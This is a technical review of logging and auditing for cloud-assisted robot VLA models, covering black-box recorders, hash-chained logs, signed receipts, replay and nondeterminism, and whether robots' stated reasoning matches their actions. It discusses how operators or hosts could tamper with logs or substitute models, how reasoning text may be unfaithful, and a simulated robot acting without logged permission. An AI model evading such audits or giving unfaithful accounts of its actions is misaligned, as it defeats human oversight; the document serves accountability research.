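Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of an open standard for it. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot disturb the robot. Winfield and his colleagues would also like robots to use these records to answer "Why did you just do that?", but acknowledge that a robot reading its own black box would break the one-way rule.

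The draft already includes several of the fields above. It has fields for each motor's commanded and actual position, the user's instructions, the state of the Wi-Fi connection, and a code for each decision with an optional reason. It also stores the robot's time separately from the recorder's. Another record names the manufacturer and a responsible person, with contact details. But almost every field about the robot's operation is optional, and none is dedicated to model versions, feature age or messages to a server. Manufacturers could put these in a free-form field, but each would probably do so in its own way.

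The suggested timing is also too slow for a VLA. Winfield and colleagues propose recording motors every 2 seconds and a camera frame every 10 seconds by default. The glass collision took 0.4 seconds from first image to impact, so there is a one in five chance of recording the motors during that time and a one in 25 chance of recording a camera frame.

Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments*, built a prototype recorder for robots that move beds and trolleys around a hospital. The recorder is a small separate computer that reads messages from the robot's internal networks and converts them to a common format. They plan to copy the data to a central server when the robot returns to its charging station.

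The recorder can save space by filtering out readings that have hardly changed. In a distributed system, however, a gap in the log may then mean either that nothing happened or that a message was lost. An occasional "no change" entry would distinguish the two. The recorder also uses a message's own timestamp if it has one and the recorder's clock if it does not, so each entry should identify which clock supplied its timestamp.

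### How much to keep

ComVLA's full set of tokens would take up nearly 80 gigabytes an hour, or about 630 gigabytes in an eight-hour shift, compared with 39 gigabytes a shift for the 32-token version. These figures assume 8-bit numbers, and storing 16-bit numbers would double them.

The other fields take up far less storage. Temel estimates 2 to 5 kilobytes per decision for structured records without images, or 70 to 175 megabytes an hour at ten decisions a second. Even so, 100,000 robots would produce more than 30 petabytes (30 million gigabytes) in six months. Temel expects compression to reduce this to between 2 and 5 petabytes, but has not tested that at scale.

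Saving the features sent to the cloud records what the cloud received. Saving compressed camera frames and recomputing the features when needed would take less storage, but ordinary image compression alters the picture slightly, so the recomputed features may differ from the originals.

Continuous recording loses the least evidence but needs the most storage. An overwriting buffer, like the one in the ethical black box, replaces the oldest records when storage is full. A 128-gigabyte card would hold 26 hours of 32-token data, or just over an hour and a half of the full set. If a worker reported an injury two days after it happened, the buffer would already have overwritten the evidence. The buffer also keeps overwriting after an accident unless somebody stops it.

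The third option is to save data only around an event, such as a sudden force on the arm. Keeping 30 seconds before the event and 10 seconds after takes 54 megabytes with 32 tokens. This works for the glass, but it misses a robot putting the wrong medicine in a drawer, because no sensor registers anything unusual. The trigger must also reach every machine. If the robot's connection drops just as it detects a collision, the cloud may overwrite its own part of the record.

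Event recordings also leave out ordinary operation, so they can't show whether a condition is more common in collisions than in uneventful movements. If every saved collision involved a feature more than 300 milliseconds old, old features would seem to be the cause, even if nearly all uneventful movements used equally old ones.

Temel suggests keeping everything for 24 hours, then keeping full records only of flagged decisions and summaries of the rest. A sensible variation for a distributed VLA is to keep the small fields for every decision, but images and features only for events and for a random sample of uneventful periods. The small fields alone would show how common old features are, and the sample would make it possible to compare images from events with images from uneventful periods.

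### Testing whether a log is complete

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) defines audit completeness as whether a system leaves enough of a trace to establish what happened, why, and under whose authority. For each test scenario, it specifies which links the log must contain. In the worked example, a kitchen robot searching for a mug opens a cabinet that requires a supervisor's approval. The robot completes the task but scores 0.6 for audit completeness because its log contains no decision on whether it was allowed to open the cabinet.

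The evaluation used 125 scenarios in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms, and no real robots. It tested four planning programs, none of them a VLA. In the 25 scenarios about unauthorised actions, the planner with permission checks and a logger scored 1.0 for audit completeness. The other three scored 0, but they had no means of logging permission decisions, so the result mostly confirms how the programs were built. It is also unclear why they scored 0 when the worked example gives 0.6 for what looks like the same omission.

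Task success would not have revealed the difference. The three planners without permission checks completed every task in these scenarios, and the one with them completed 84 per cent. Qin and colleagues suggest that a VLA such as π0 could take part if developers added an external permission checker and logger. They did not test whether an investigator could join the logs of several machines, which is the harder problem here. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that high scores predict better outcomes in real deployments.

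### Recording homes and workers

A log detailed enough to explain a collision also records a lot about the people nearby. The ethical black box includes fields for camera frames, sound clips and everything a user tells the robot. In a home, these can reveal visitors, illnesses and arguments. In a warehouse, they can show how fast each worker moves and how often they take a break. An employer might then use data collected for safety to discipline staff.

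The simplest protection is to keep less data. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a record-keeping check on whether a company's retention and deletion policies limit it to necessary records, in line with EU data protection law. Short buffers help, as does storing images separately from the rest of the log. In Li's design, large sensor files are kept in separate stores and the log contains only their identifiers. An operator could then delete the images after a week and keep the times, versions and parents for much longer, though nobody could run the model on those images again.

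Sending fewer tokens also reduces exposure. In the examples from Liu and colleagues, the tokens that ComVLA selects cluster around the gripper, the object and its destination, so most of a person in the background may be left out, but a person to whom the robot is handing a cup would still be included. It is often possible to train a network to turn features back into a recognisable picture, so features are not anonymous just because they look like meaningless numbers.

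Blurring faces keeps casual viewers from recognizing people, but it changes the model's input, so a replay from the blurred image might produce a different movement. An operator could keep a blurred copy for everyday use and an encrypted original for accidents, which two parties, such as the employer and a workers' representative, must unlock together. The log can identify operators by code numbers, with the list of names kept elsewhere, and should record everyone who opens the log.

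The log's small fields, such as timestamps, need protection too. Even if every image is deleted, the times of a household's commands show when somebody is home, and the times of a worker's approvals show how quickly that person works.

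## How can an outsider check that a log is true?

The log of the glass collision records that the arm acted on a feature 400 milliseconds old. An insurer might doubt this because somebody may have changed the entry afterwards, or because it may have been wrong when the software wrote it. For instance, the entry may list backbone version 3.2 when the cloud host was running a cheaper version. Cryptography helps with later changes, but to settle whether the original entry was right, somebody has to run the model again and compare the results.

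### Chaining the records

A hash function turns any data into a short, fixed-length fingerprint called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changed data almost certainly gives a different one. In a hash chain, each record's hash is computed from the record's content and the previous record's hash.

A toy version with two-digit hashes shows why this helps. Each record's hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 10, adding the new record's feature age in milliseconds, and dividing by 97. Suppose three movements used features 350, 400 and 450 milliseconds old, and the second movement hit the glass.

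| Record | Feature age | Sum before dividing by 97 | Hash | Hash if 400 becomes 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 0 + 350 = 350 | 59 | 59 |
| 2 | 400 | 590 + 400 = 990 | 20 | 11 |
| 3 | 450 | 200 + 450 = 650 | 68 | 75 |

If the robot's operator changes 400 to 100 to make the feature look fresh, the second record no longer matches its stored hash of 20. The operator can replace the 20 with 11, but then the third record's hash has to change from 68 to 75. If the operator rewrites every later hash, the chain is consistent again, but anyone who wrote down the 68 beforehand will notice the change.

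The toy function is easy to defeat because an age of 303 gives the same remainder as an age of 400. SHA-256, a standard function for this purpose, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same hash.

Li built such a chain into Traceable World State, the system of numbered scene revisions. The hash of record i is

hᵢ = SHA256(C(vᵢ, i, hᵢ₋₁, uᵢ))

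Here uᵢ is the update to the scene, vᵢ is the version of the record format, and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash. C writes these items in a fixed order and encoding, so that two programs given the same content calculate the same hash.

Li tested the chain on logs from 103 simulated robot runs. In separate copies of each log, Li altered one record, deleted one from the middle, swapped two neighbouring records and duplicated one. Checking the chain revealed all 412 changes, whereas checking only that each line of a plain log was readable revealed none. This result follows from the mathematics, so the test mainly shows that the software works as intended. The chained log took up 1.72 per cent more storage than the plain log.

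Writing was much slower. Adding 500 records one at a time took 52 seconds, about twice the 25 seconds that a robot logging 20 decisions a second takes to produce them. Li's program checks the whole existing chain before it adds each record, so the total work grows with the square of the log's length. Hashing itself takes little time. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system for software agents that took a median of about 48 microseconds to chain and store a record.

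Bindschaedler and his colleagues also found that the chain alone doesn't reveal changes to the final record, because no later record exists to expose them. When they tampered with a log of 10,000 records at ten positions, the chain detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, and missed only those at the final record. If a robot stops after a collision, that record may be the one in dispute. Li's chain has the same weakness when somebody cuts off the end of a log, and it also can't detect when somebody replaces the whole log and calculates a new chain. Detecting either kind of tampering requires a hash that somebody else keeps.

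### Trees, signatures and outside checkpoints

To check one record in a hash chain against a trusted final hash, an outsider needs every record after it. For a household robot, that could mean handing over a whole day of records from inside the home to settle a question about one second.

A Merkle tree avoids this. For a log of eight records, the software hashes each record, combines the hashes in pairs to get four, combines those to get two, and combines those to get a single root. To prove that the first record belongs to the log, the operator supplies that record and three hashes: the second record's, the combined hash of the third and fourth, and the combined hash of the last four. The outsider hashes the record, combines the result with the three hashes in turn, and compares the final hash with the root, without seeing the other seven records.

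The proof grows slowly as the log gets longer. For 10,000 records it contains 14 hashes, or about one kilobyte in the format Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal (2026) use in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments*. They designed their software for small connected devices but measured it on a workstation, where it processed more than 130,000 records a second with under 5 megabytes of memory.

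A root is useful only if the outsider knows where it came from. To make a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to produce a code that anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this root. It does not show when they signed it, and an operator could sign a revised log a month later. An outside checkpoint provides evidence of the time, because the operator regularly sends the latest root to somebody who will keep it.

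The recent designs for software agents differ mainly in who that is. The recorder in *NovaFabric* gets a signed timestamp from a separate authority and enters each sealed session in an append-only log. Independent witnesses sign the log's checkpoints too, so that whoever runs it cannot show two auditors different histories. Bindschaedler and his colleagues publish their checkpoints on a public blockchain. After every 100 records, their software combines the new Merkle root M with the previous checkpoint R:

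Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two values. Adding the Merkle roots raised the detection rate for edits and deletions, including changes to the last record, to 100 per cent. But only publication exposed a fork, in which the operator keeps two versions of the log, each consistent.

At the assumed fees, checkpoints for 100,000 records cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a cheaper network that runs on top of it. A robot that logs 20 records a second would publish a checkpoint every five seconds, which would cost about $13 per eight-hour shift on the cheaper network. Until a checkpoint is published, the operator can rewrite the newest records without leaving a trace. If the robot loses its connection, that period gets longer, possibly just before a network fault contributes to an accident.

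Bindschaedler and colleagues think a public blockchain is worth using only when the parties have not agreed in advance on a neutral intermediary. A robot's operator and its cloud host normally have a contract and could name a timestamp authority in it. If they did, *NovaFabric*'s approach would serve the same purpose as the blockchain.

### Receipts between machines

Li's single-writer chain is not enough for a distributed VLA, but each machine can keep its own chain and sign receipts for what it exchanges with the others. For decision D7 in the glass example, the exchange could go like this:

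1. The robot sends its 32 image tokens and signs their hash.
2. The cloud signs a receipt containing that hash.
3. The cloud sends back the feature and signs its hash together with the hash of the tokens and the model version.
4. The robot signs a receipt for the feature.

Each machine stores the other's signatures in its own chain, so the robot still has the signed receipt if the cloud host later deletes D7. If the robot's operator falsely claims to have sent an image that showed the glass in its new place, the hash of that image's tokens will not match the hash the cloud signed.

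Receipts also prove the causal order of events to an outsider, because the cloud could not have signed the hash of the tokens before the robot produced them.

Some designs for software agents already contain parts of this scheme. In Agent Flight Recorder, when one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent's record includes the hash of the first agent's request. *NovaFabric* describes a related design, Notarized Agents, in which the service that receives a call signs the receipt, so the agent's owner does not have to rely on the agent's own account.

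A missing receipt is harder to interpret. The tokens may never have arrived, the receipt may have been lost on the way back, or the cloud host may have refused to sign. Numbering the messages helps narrow this down, since receipts for messages 6 and 8 but not 7 show that something went wrong with message 7 or its receipt. If both companies agree to delete the same entry before the next checkpoint, an outsider will find no mismatch. If one company runs both machines, the receipts are little better as evidence than the company's own claims.

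### False and missing entries

A chain protects false entries as well as true ones. If a camera driver repeats an old frame under a new timestamp, the chain will preserve the false frame. An outsider could detect the error only by comparing the frame with another source, such as the ceiling camera.

A log can also pass every integrity check and still lack much of the evidence. In *NovaFabric*'s evaluation, the verifier rejected all three kinds of tampering tested. The logs recorded every expected call to a model but, on average, only 65 per cent of the kinds of evidence that the ten test scenarios should have left. The recorder doesn't yet capture some kinds of event, and the evaluation uncovered a bug, since fixed, that had silently left out three kinds. The recorder is designed to drop records when its storage is full rather than delay the agent. A robot's recorder needs to do the same,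 because a pause in control could be dangerous, but it should count the records it drops.

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system does not guarantee a complete log. An action that bypasses the recorder will not appear in it. They suggest using a protected part of the processor to run the software that every action must pass through, so that outsiders can verify which program is running. On a robot, that software would be the program that sends commands to the motors. An operator would then find it much harder to move the arm without leaving a record, but Bindschaedler and colleagues have not built this yet.

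The other weakness is that whoever holds the signing key in *NovaFabric*'s design can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it. If the robot's operator is under suspicion and holds the robot's key, the signature proves only that the operator vouches for the log. An intruder who takes over the robot's computer can also sign false new entries, although earlier checkpoints still protect the old ones. Receipts from the cloud host are stronger evidence against the operator because a different company holds the key that signs them.

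### Playback, recomputation and simulation

Even if the log passes all these checks, the insurer may doubt that backbone version 3.2 would have produced the recorded feature. The usual response is to replay the decision, but engineers use "replay" for three different procedures.

| Procedure | What runs again | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Playback | Nothing, or only the software around the model | The recorded sequence, and how the other software handled the recorded outputs |
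| Recomputation | The model, on its recorded inputs | Whether the recorded model gives the recorded output |
| Closed-loop simulation | The model, with a simulated robot and scene | How often the system behaves this way in similar conditions |

Li replayed all 103 runs exactly, but by playing back recordings without running a neural network, so the perfect score is not evidence that a VLA would produce the same actions again.

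*NovaFabric* distinguishes several replay modes. One only displays the recorded events, without executing anything. The default mode reruns the agent's software and supplies the model's answers from the log. In ten scenarios, it never called a live model. However, only two of ten workloads that used tools finished, because the recorder cannot yet supply the tools' recorded answers and the software called the real tools instead. A robot planner's tools may include the arm, so a replay could move it. *NovaFabric* has a safeguard that replaces risky tools with harmless stand-ins, but anyone replaying a robot's log should still disconnect the motors first.

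### Why a recomputed movement may differ

If the log of a diffusion or flow-matching model contains neither the random starting numbers nor their seed, an outsider who reruns the model and gets a different movement can't conclude anything about the first run from the difference.

Rounding causes differences even without random input. In single precision, a common number format, a computer can store 100,000,000 exactly, but the next number it can store is 100,000,008. So it calculates

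(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

because the 1 disappears in the first step. In a different order, the same three numbers give

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

A neural network adds up thousands of numbers for each result, so the order of addition affects the last digits.

A model's answer to the same input can change depending on how busy the server is. Servers process several customers' requests together as a batch, and the software divides up the additions differently depending on the batch's size. The experiments in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* point to this as the cause of the differing answers. Many engineers had blamed processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but repeating one multiplication of large tables of numbers 1,000 times on the same chip gave identical results.

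The researchers sent one question 1,000 times to a language model set to always choose the most probable token. They got 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers began to give Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers switched to software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, that software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same remedy in SGLang, a program for running language models on servers.

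Robots that share a server have the same problem. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) presents an edge server with four graphics processors that can serve up to 64 robots. The server groups their requests into batches to save time, so the last digits of one arm's movement values may depend on whether another robot sent a request at the same moment. Logging the batch size would help, but the make-up of the batch can matter too (*God Does Not Play Dice*, 2026).

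A difference in the last digits is usually harmless in a single movement, but each movement changes the next camera image, so small differences can grow. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports two tests of one VLA on the same 210 starting positions, first with 21 simulations running in parallel and then with 14. The VLA succeeded 136 times in both tests, but 56 results changed, half of them from success to failure and half the other way. Running fewer simulations in parallel may also have changed the random numbers each one received, so rounding may not explain all 56 changes.

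Hardware and software add further differences. In *LoopQ*, Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026) ran identical model files on two data-centre processors and a Jetson Thor. The outcomes of identical simulated tasks agreed 90 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the model and its precision. When they ran the same π0.5 file in another team's software, its success rate on a harder version of LIBERO was 3.7 points lower. The other software reused the same random numbers for every prediction, which is consistent with about half of that gap. The rest may come from how it prepared the images.

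The model itself may also change without notice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen. The bug went unnoticed for weeks, during which a customer's log would have shown the same model name as before.

In the glass example, the two halves of the decision therefore need different standards. The action head ran on the robot's computer, served no other robot and used no random input, so an investigator with the same kind of computer and the same software should be able to reproduce movement D7-3 exactly. The cloud backbone may have processed the robot's request in a batch with other customers' requests, so the recomputed feature will probably be close to the recorded one but not identical.

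### How close is close enough?

Karvonen and colleagues developed a way to judge near matches for language models. The provider and the auditor agree on a random seed. The auditor then feeds the input and the provider's claimed output into a trusted copy of the model. For each token, the model gives every candidate a score ℓ, and the seed determines a random amount g to add to it, scaled by the temperature T, a setting for how random the choice should be. The candidate with the highest total wins. If the auditor's winner a differs from the provider's claimed token p, the auditor calculates the gap:

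δ = (ℓₐ + T·gₐ) − (ℓₚ + T·gₚ)

If the totals are 8.00 and 7.98, rounding could easily have swapped the two tokens. A gap of 3 suggests a different model or different settings. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on all the hardware the provider is allowed to use.

In tests of the method, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, it could distinguish a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost without error. OpenVLA generates seven tokens per movement, so 300 tokens cover about 43 movements. Nobody appears to have tried the method on a VLA. If it works as well there, it would show which model the host was running around the time of the collision, but not which model produced the one movement that hit the glass.

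A model like π0.5 outputs continuous numbers, so an auditor has to decide how large a difference to accept. Bukhari and colleagues found that an 8-bit version of π0.5 changed the predicted movements by 0.2 per cent on average, and one of the 4-bit versions changed them by 3.6 per cent. An auditor who set the limit at 1 per cent would detect the 4-bit substitution but miss the 8-bit one. The size of the difference is also a poor guide to how much performance suffers. On the harder tasks, that 4-bit version succeeded about as often as the original, while another, with a difference of 3.3 per cent, succeeded 2.3 percentage points less often.

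Karvonen and colleagues' second method compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal results and can detect 4-bit weights from only two tokens. In split inference, the features that the cloud sends to the robot could serve the same purpose. An auditor could recompute those features from the recorded image tokens and would need nothing extra from the host except access to the model.

A match of this kind shows that the recorded input and output fit the model, but not that the host ran the model at the time, because the host could have calculated a matching pair afterwards. Cryptographic proofs of a model's computation have the same limit. They let an outsider verify the result without repeating the calculation, but as *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) explains, proving what a standard version of the model would output is no evidence that the original run took place. The cloud's signed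 receipt for D7 fills this gap because it fixes the feature at the time of the collision. Recomputation then shows whether that feature came from the model the host named.

The random numbers need similar protection, because a host that can choose the seed can try several and keep the output it likes best. In *Sable* (2026), a system for proving a language model's output exactly, the seed is a hash of the model's weights, the input, the settings and a random number from the customer. A robot could send its own random number with each request.

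### Running the scene again

Recomputation covers only one prediction, so to find out whether a more recent feature would have saved the glass, an investigator has to simulate the arm's movement, give the model the new view, and repeat.

One such run proves little. *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026) shows that a VLA can both succeed and fail in the same scene when only its starting random numbers change. The investigator therefore needs many runs under each condition. If the arm hit the glass in 90 of 100 runs with the old feature and in 5 of 100 with a fresh one, the feature's age would be a likely cause, provided the simulator is similar enough to the real table.

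Repeating the task with the real robot has the same problem, and each trial takes longer. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a model succeeded with seven of ten object placements, but with two of the same ten six days later. So if the operator shows an inspector that the arm can clear the table without touching the glass, that is weak evidence about what happened on the day of the collision.

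## Does the robot's stated reasoning explain its action?

Some VLA models generate text before they generate a movement. Engineers call this embodied chain of thought, after the intermediate text that language models generate before an answer. In the glass example, such a model might have output: "The glass is left of the plate. The path to the plate is clear. Move right and lower the gripper." This text is easy to log and read, since it takes up only a few hundred bytes and gives a reason in plain words. But experiments on current models show that something else often determines the movement, so the stated reason may not explain it.

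### Useful text and faithful text

*Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. The model rephrases the task, lists a plan, picks the current subtask and a rough direction of movement, and lists the visible objects before outputting the action. Each part can influence the next, because the network takes the text so far as input. But the network also has the image and the instruction, and it can learn to compute the movement from those alone.

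*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that selected the action. Training a model to describe scenes might improve its driving even if the text it generates on the road has no effect on the steering. Wrong text can also make the driving worse when it does control the steering. An investigator needs to know whether the reasoning is faithful, but benchmarks mostly measure performance.

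To see whether the two go together, Foutter and colleagues compared two checkpoints (saved versions) of Alpamayo, Nvidia's family of driving models. One had learned by imitating annotated drives. The other was also trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that score well. For each of 200 driving samples, an annotator judged whether each checkpoint's text matched the image of the scene and whether the two texts differed in substance. The researchers then compared the errors in the checkpoints' predicted paths.

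The later checkpoint's sideways error fell most reliably when its text was also better. But that checkpoint often predicted a better path when the text had not changed, when neither checkpoint's text matched the scene, and even when the earlier checkpoint's text was better. Better driving is therefore weak evidence of better reasons. Foutter and colleagues call the link between better text and better paths inconclusive. They did not alter the text in this comparison, so it can't show what determined any particular path.

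### Five consistency checks

Foutter and colleagues then trained their own driving model, which outputs a description of the scene, a justification, a decision from a fixed list, and a path for the next six seconds. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the lane, the next lane is clear, and the model decides to change lanes. Five checks compare the parts of its output:

| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
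| Image and scene description | The text mentions a tree, but the image shows none |
| Scene description and justification | The justification relies on a clear lane that the description says is occupied |
| Justification and decision | The justification is for changing lanes, but the decision is to keep the lane |
| Decision and path | The decision is to change lanes, but the path stays in the lane |
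| Justification and path | The justification calls for slowing down, but the car speeds up |

Each of the five checks gives 1 for consistent or 0 for inconsistent. The overall score is their product, so one failure makes it 0.

Foutter and colleagues define a perfectly faithful model as one in which each part depends only on the one before, and the path depends only on the decision. An inconsistency would then mean that something outside the text had affected the result, so a perfectly faithful model must pass the checks. But an unfaithful model could pass too, by computing the lane change directly from the image and generating a matching justification alongside it. The checks cannot detect this because they compare only the outputs.

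Even the claim that passing is necessary assumes that each part follows correctly from the one before. If a car mistakes a shadow for a tree and changes lanes because of it, the text gives the real cause and would be very useful to an investigator, but it fails the first check. That check is better understood as a test of accuracy.

Foutter and colleagues also used the checks for training. They first found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts matched those of the majority of four human annotators 87 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the check, and then had it label 40,000 examples. They trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to predict these labels, and used it as a critic that rewards a driving model for consistent output as well as accurate paths.

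On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, the resulting model passed all five checks 61.4 per cent of the time. That is 4 percentage points more than a model rewarded for matching reference explanations, and 18 points more than one rewarded only for accurate paths. Its path error was about 4 per cent higher than that of the path-only model. Gemini also judged these results, so part of the gain may come from the model learning what Gemini accepts.

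A further test used 66 scenes to which Gemini had added a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist. The new model recognised the hazard in its text and changed its path accordingly in 7.6 per cent of them, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes compared with three, so the 1.6-fold improvement in responsiveness that Foutter and colleagues report is based on a difference of about two scenes.

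### Changing the reason to see whether the action follows

An investigator could test this more directly by editing the fallen tree out of the camera image and running the model again. If the tree was the reason for changing lanes, the car should now go straight on. Or the investigator could leave the image alone and overwrite the stated decision with "keep lane". If the car still changes lanes, the stated decision did not control it.

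Any edit can disturb a network a little, even one that leaves the meaning alone. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, therefore subtract the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

effect of the edit = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

Here D is the average distance between the paths the model predicts from the two texts. It is compared with the change in the path when the cameras are blanked out. Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's stated decision changed the path 19 per cent as much as blanking out the cameras did. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, responded mainly to whether normal text was present. Deleting the text or replacing it with dots had about 16 per cent of the camera effect on average, while changing its meaning had 3 per cent.

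Manalu and colleagues also edited out the objects that three models had named as reasons. The models never cited the missing objects in their new reasoning, but their new paths did not always match that reasoning.

A model's text and path can also conflict when neither has been edited. When Alpamayo 1.5's text clearly specified a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes. Part of Alpamayo's mismatch may come from the measure, because a car that edges left in its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it started.

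Agreement between text and action can also mislead. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that, of three models, ORION produced text that best matched its changes of speed. Yet inserting text that had previously accompanied braking shortened the predicted path at 81.9 per cent of steps, and inserting the same words in random order did so at 81.4 per cent. Repeating the single word "depicts" had an even stronger effect. The text and the braking apparently agreed because both depended on the same image.

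Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. On an empty simulated road, inserting text about a car ahead made it travel 20 metres less in about six seconds. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the simulator's images were unfamiliar to the model, which probably increased its reliance on text. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that the text had no measurable influence on the same model's path in any configuration. Whether the text seems decisive or irrelevant therefore depends on the test, and neither result establishes what happened in a particular accident.

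Tests on a robot arm conflict in a similar way. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) used DeepThinkVLA, which generates new reasoning text before every ten movements. Naming the wrong object in the instruction cut success in simulation from 97.3 to 11.5 per cent. Success rose to 59.3 per cent when they kept the wrong instruction but inserted the text that the model generates from the correct instruction. With a correct instruction and the wrong objects in the text, success was 76.5 per cent.

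In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) altered the same model's reasoning text while keeping the instruction correct. The model succeeded in 86 to 91 per cent of episodes whether the text was original, corrected, partly reversed, gibberish or missing. The choice of tasks may explain why this result differs from that of Trinh and colleagues, who used a scene that allows ten different goals, so only words can identify the right one. On LIBERO's other task sets, naming the wrong objects in the text lowered success by 3 to 6 percentage points, too little for Karnik and colleagues to detect with 100 episodes per condition.

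Karnik and colleagues also compared text about grasping or releasing with how the gripper's fingers then moved. The fingers moved as stated in 9.0 per cent of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9 per cent, and hardly moved in the rest. Much of this lack of movement may be harmless, since the model can generate "grasp the mug" while the arm is still approaching it. The mismatch is harder to excuse for text about releasing, because the fingers closed after 23.7 per cent of such statements and opened after only 8.7 per cent.

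### Choosing actions that match the text

Developers can also enforce agreement between the stated plan and the action while the robot is running. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that outputs a plan step, such as "pick up the soup", and then generates ten candidate action sequences for it. A simulator predicts the outcome of each, and GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the plan step. The robot executes the first sequence that passes. In one example without this check, the arm picked up the cream cheese although the plan named the soup.

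The system succeeded in 94 to 97 per cent of trials on familiar LIBERO tasks and outperformed earlier methods by up to 15 per cent on new combinations of known skills. All the tests were in simulation, where the system could use exact copies of the scene to predict each outcome. A real robot would need a learned model or detailed digital copy of its surroundings. GPT-4o can also misjudge fine contact between gripper and object.

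Wu and colleagues call this agreement faithfulness, meaning that the action achieves what the text describes. The text may still be a poor account of how the model generated the candidates. But it helps determine which candidate the robot executes, so a log of all the candidates, including the rejected ones, and GPT-4o's verdicts would record part of the cause. The check covers only the plan step, so a sequence that picks up the plate but knocks over the glass on the way might pass.

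### Text from the cloud about an older image

Generating reasoning text is slow. In simulated tasks, Duan and colleagues measured about 5 seconds per action for the original form of embodied chain of thought on a desktop graphics card. Their system, Fast ECoT, cuts this to 2.2 seconds by reusing earlier text as context, so that it can generate all the parts in parallel. This works because much of the text stays the same from one step to the next, with only 8.4 per cent of the plan changing on average. An asynchronous version takes 0.7 seconds per action because it acts on the latest stored text while generating new text in the background.

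To measure faithfulness, Duan and colleagues stopped the text after each part and made the model output an action. They then measured the distance between that action and the one produced after the complete text. If the two actions are identical, the remaining text made no difference. A larger distance shows that the action depended on the text, though not necessarily on its meaning, as the shuffled words in ORION's case illustrate.

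By this measure, the parallel version was about as faithful as the original for most parts of the text. The asynchronous version was generally less faithful, which Duan and colleagues attribute to the longer gap between text and action. The success rate did not reflect this, as it was higher for the asynchronous version (77.5 per cent) than for the original (70.3 per cent).

A robot that receives its text from the cloud has the same time gap, plus the network delay. In the glass example, the cloud would have generated "The path to the plate is clear" from the old frame, in which the path was clear. An investigator who compares the sentence with the scene at the moment of impact could wrongly conclude that the cloud model overlooked the glass. If the robot's action head also used a current image, as in CloudEdgeVLA, the sentence leaves out an input that may have determined the movement.

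The log should therefore link the text to its source frame, just as it records feature age. In an asynchronous system, each part of the text needs its own link, because the plan may come from one image and the list of objects from another. The log should also contain the text that the action head received, which may differ from what the cloud generated. Trinh and colleagues point out that anyone who controls the software between the cloud and the action head can replace the text and so redirect the robot.

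Even newly generated text may be too coarse to explain a single movement. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, note that one sentence can cover many action chunks and is only weakly tied to the immediate action. For example, "Move the plate" fits both a path that misses a glass and one that hits it. Their model reasons in arrays of numbers instead of sentences, which helped it outperform π0.5 on two real robots but means there is no written reasoning to log.

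### What the text is good for

The best argument for such text is that people can correct it. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which human feedback on the text raised a robot's success on its hardest tasks from 32 to 80 per cent. Karnik and colleagues automated the correction with a second model. It estimates, while the text is being generated, whether the text will turn out to be correct, and steers the wording if not. On 300 difficult simulated drives, this cut Alpamayo 1.5's collision rate from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent, but the improvement across all 888 drives was not statistically significant. The method also made DeepThinkVLA's text more accurate, but did not improve its task success.

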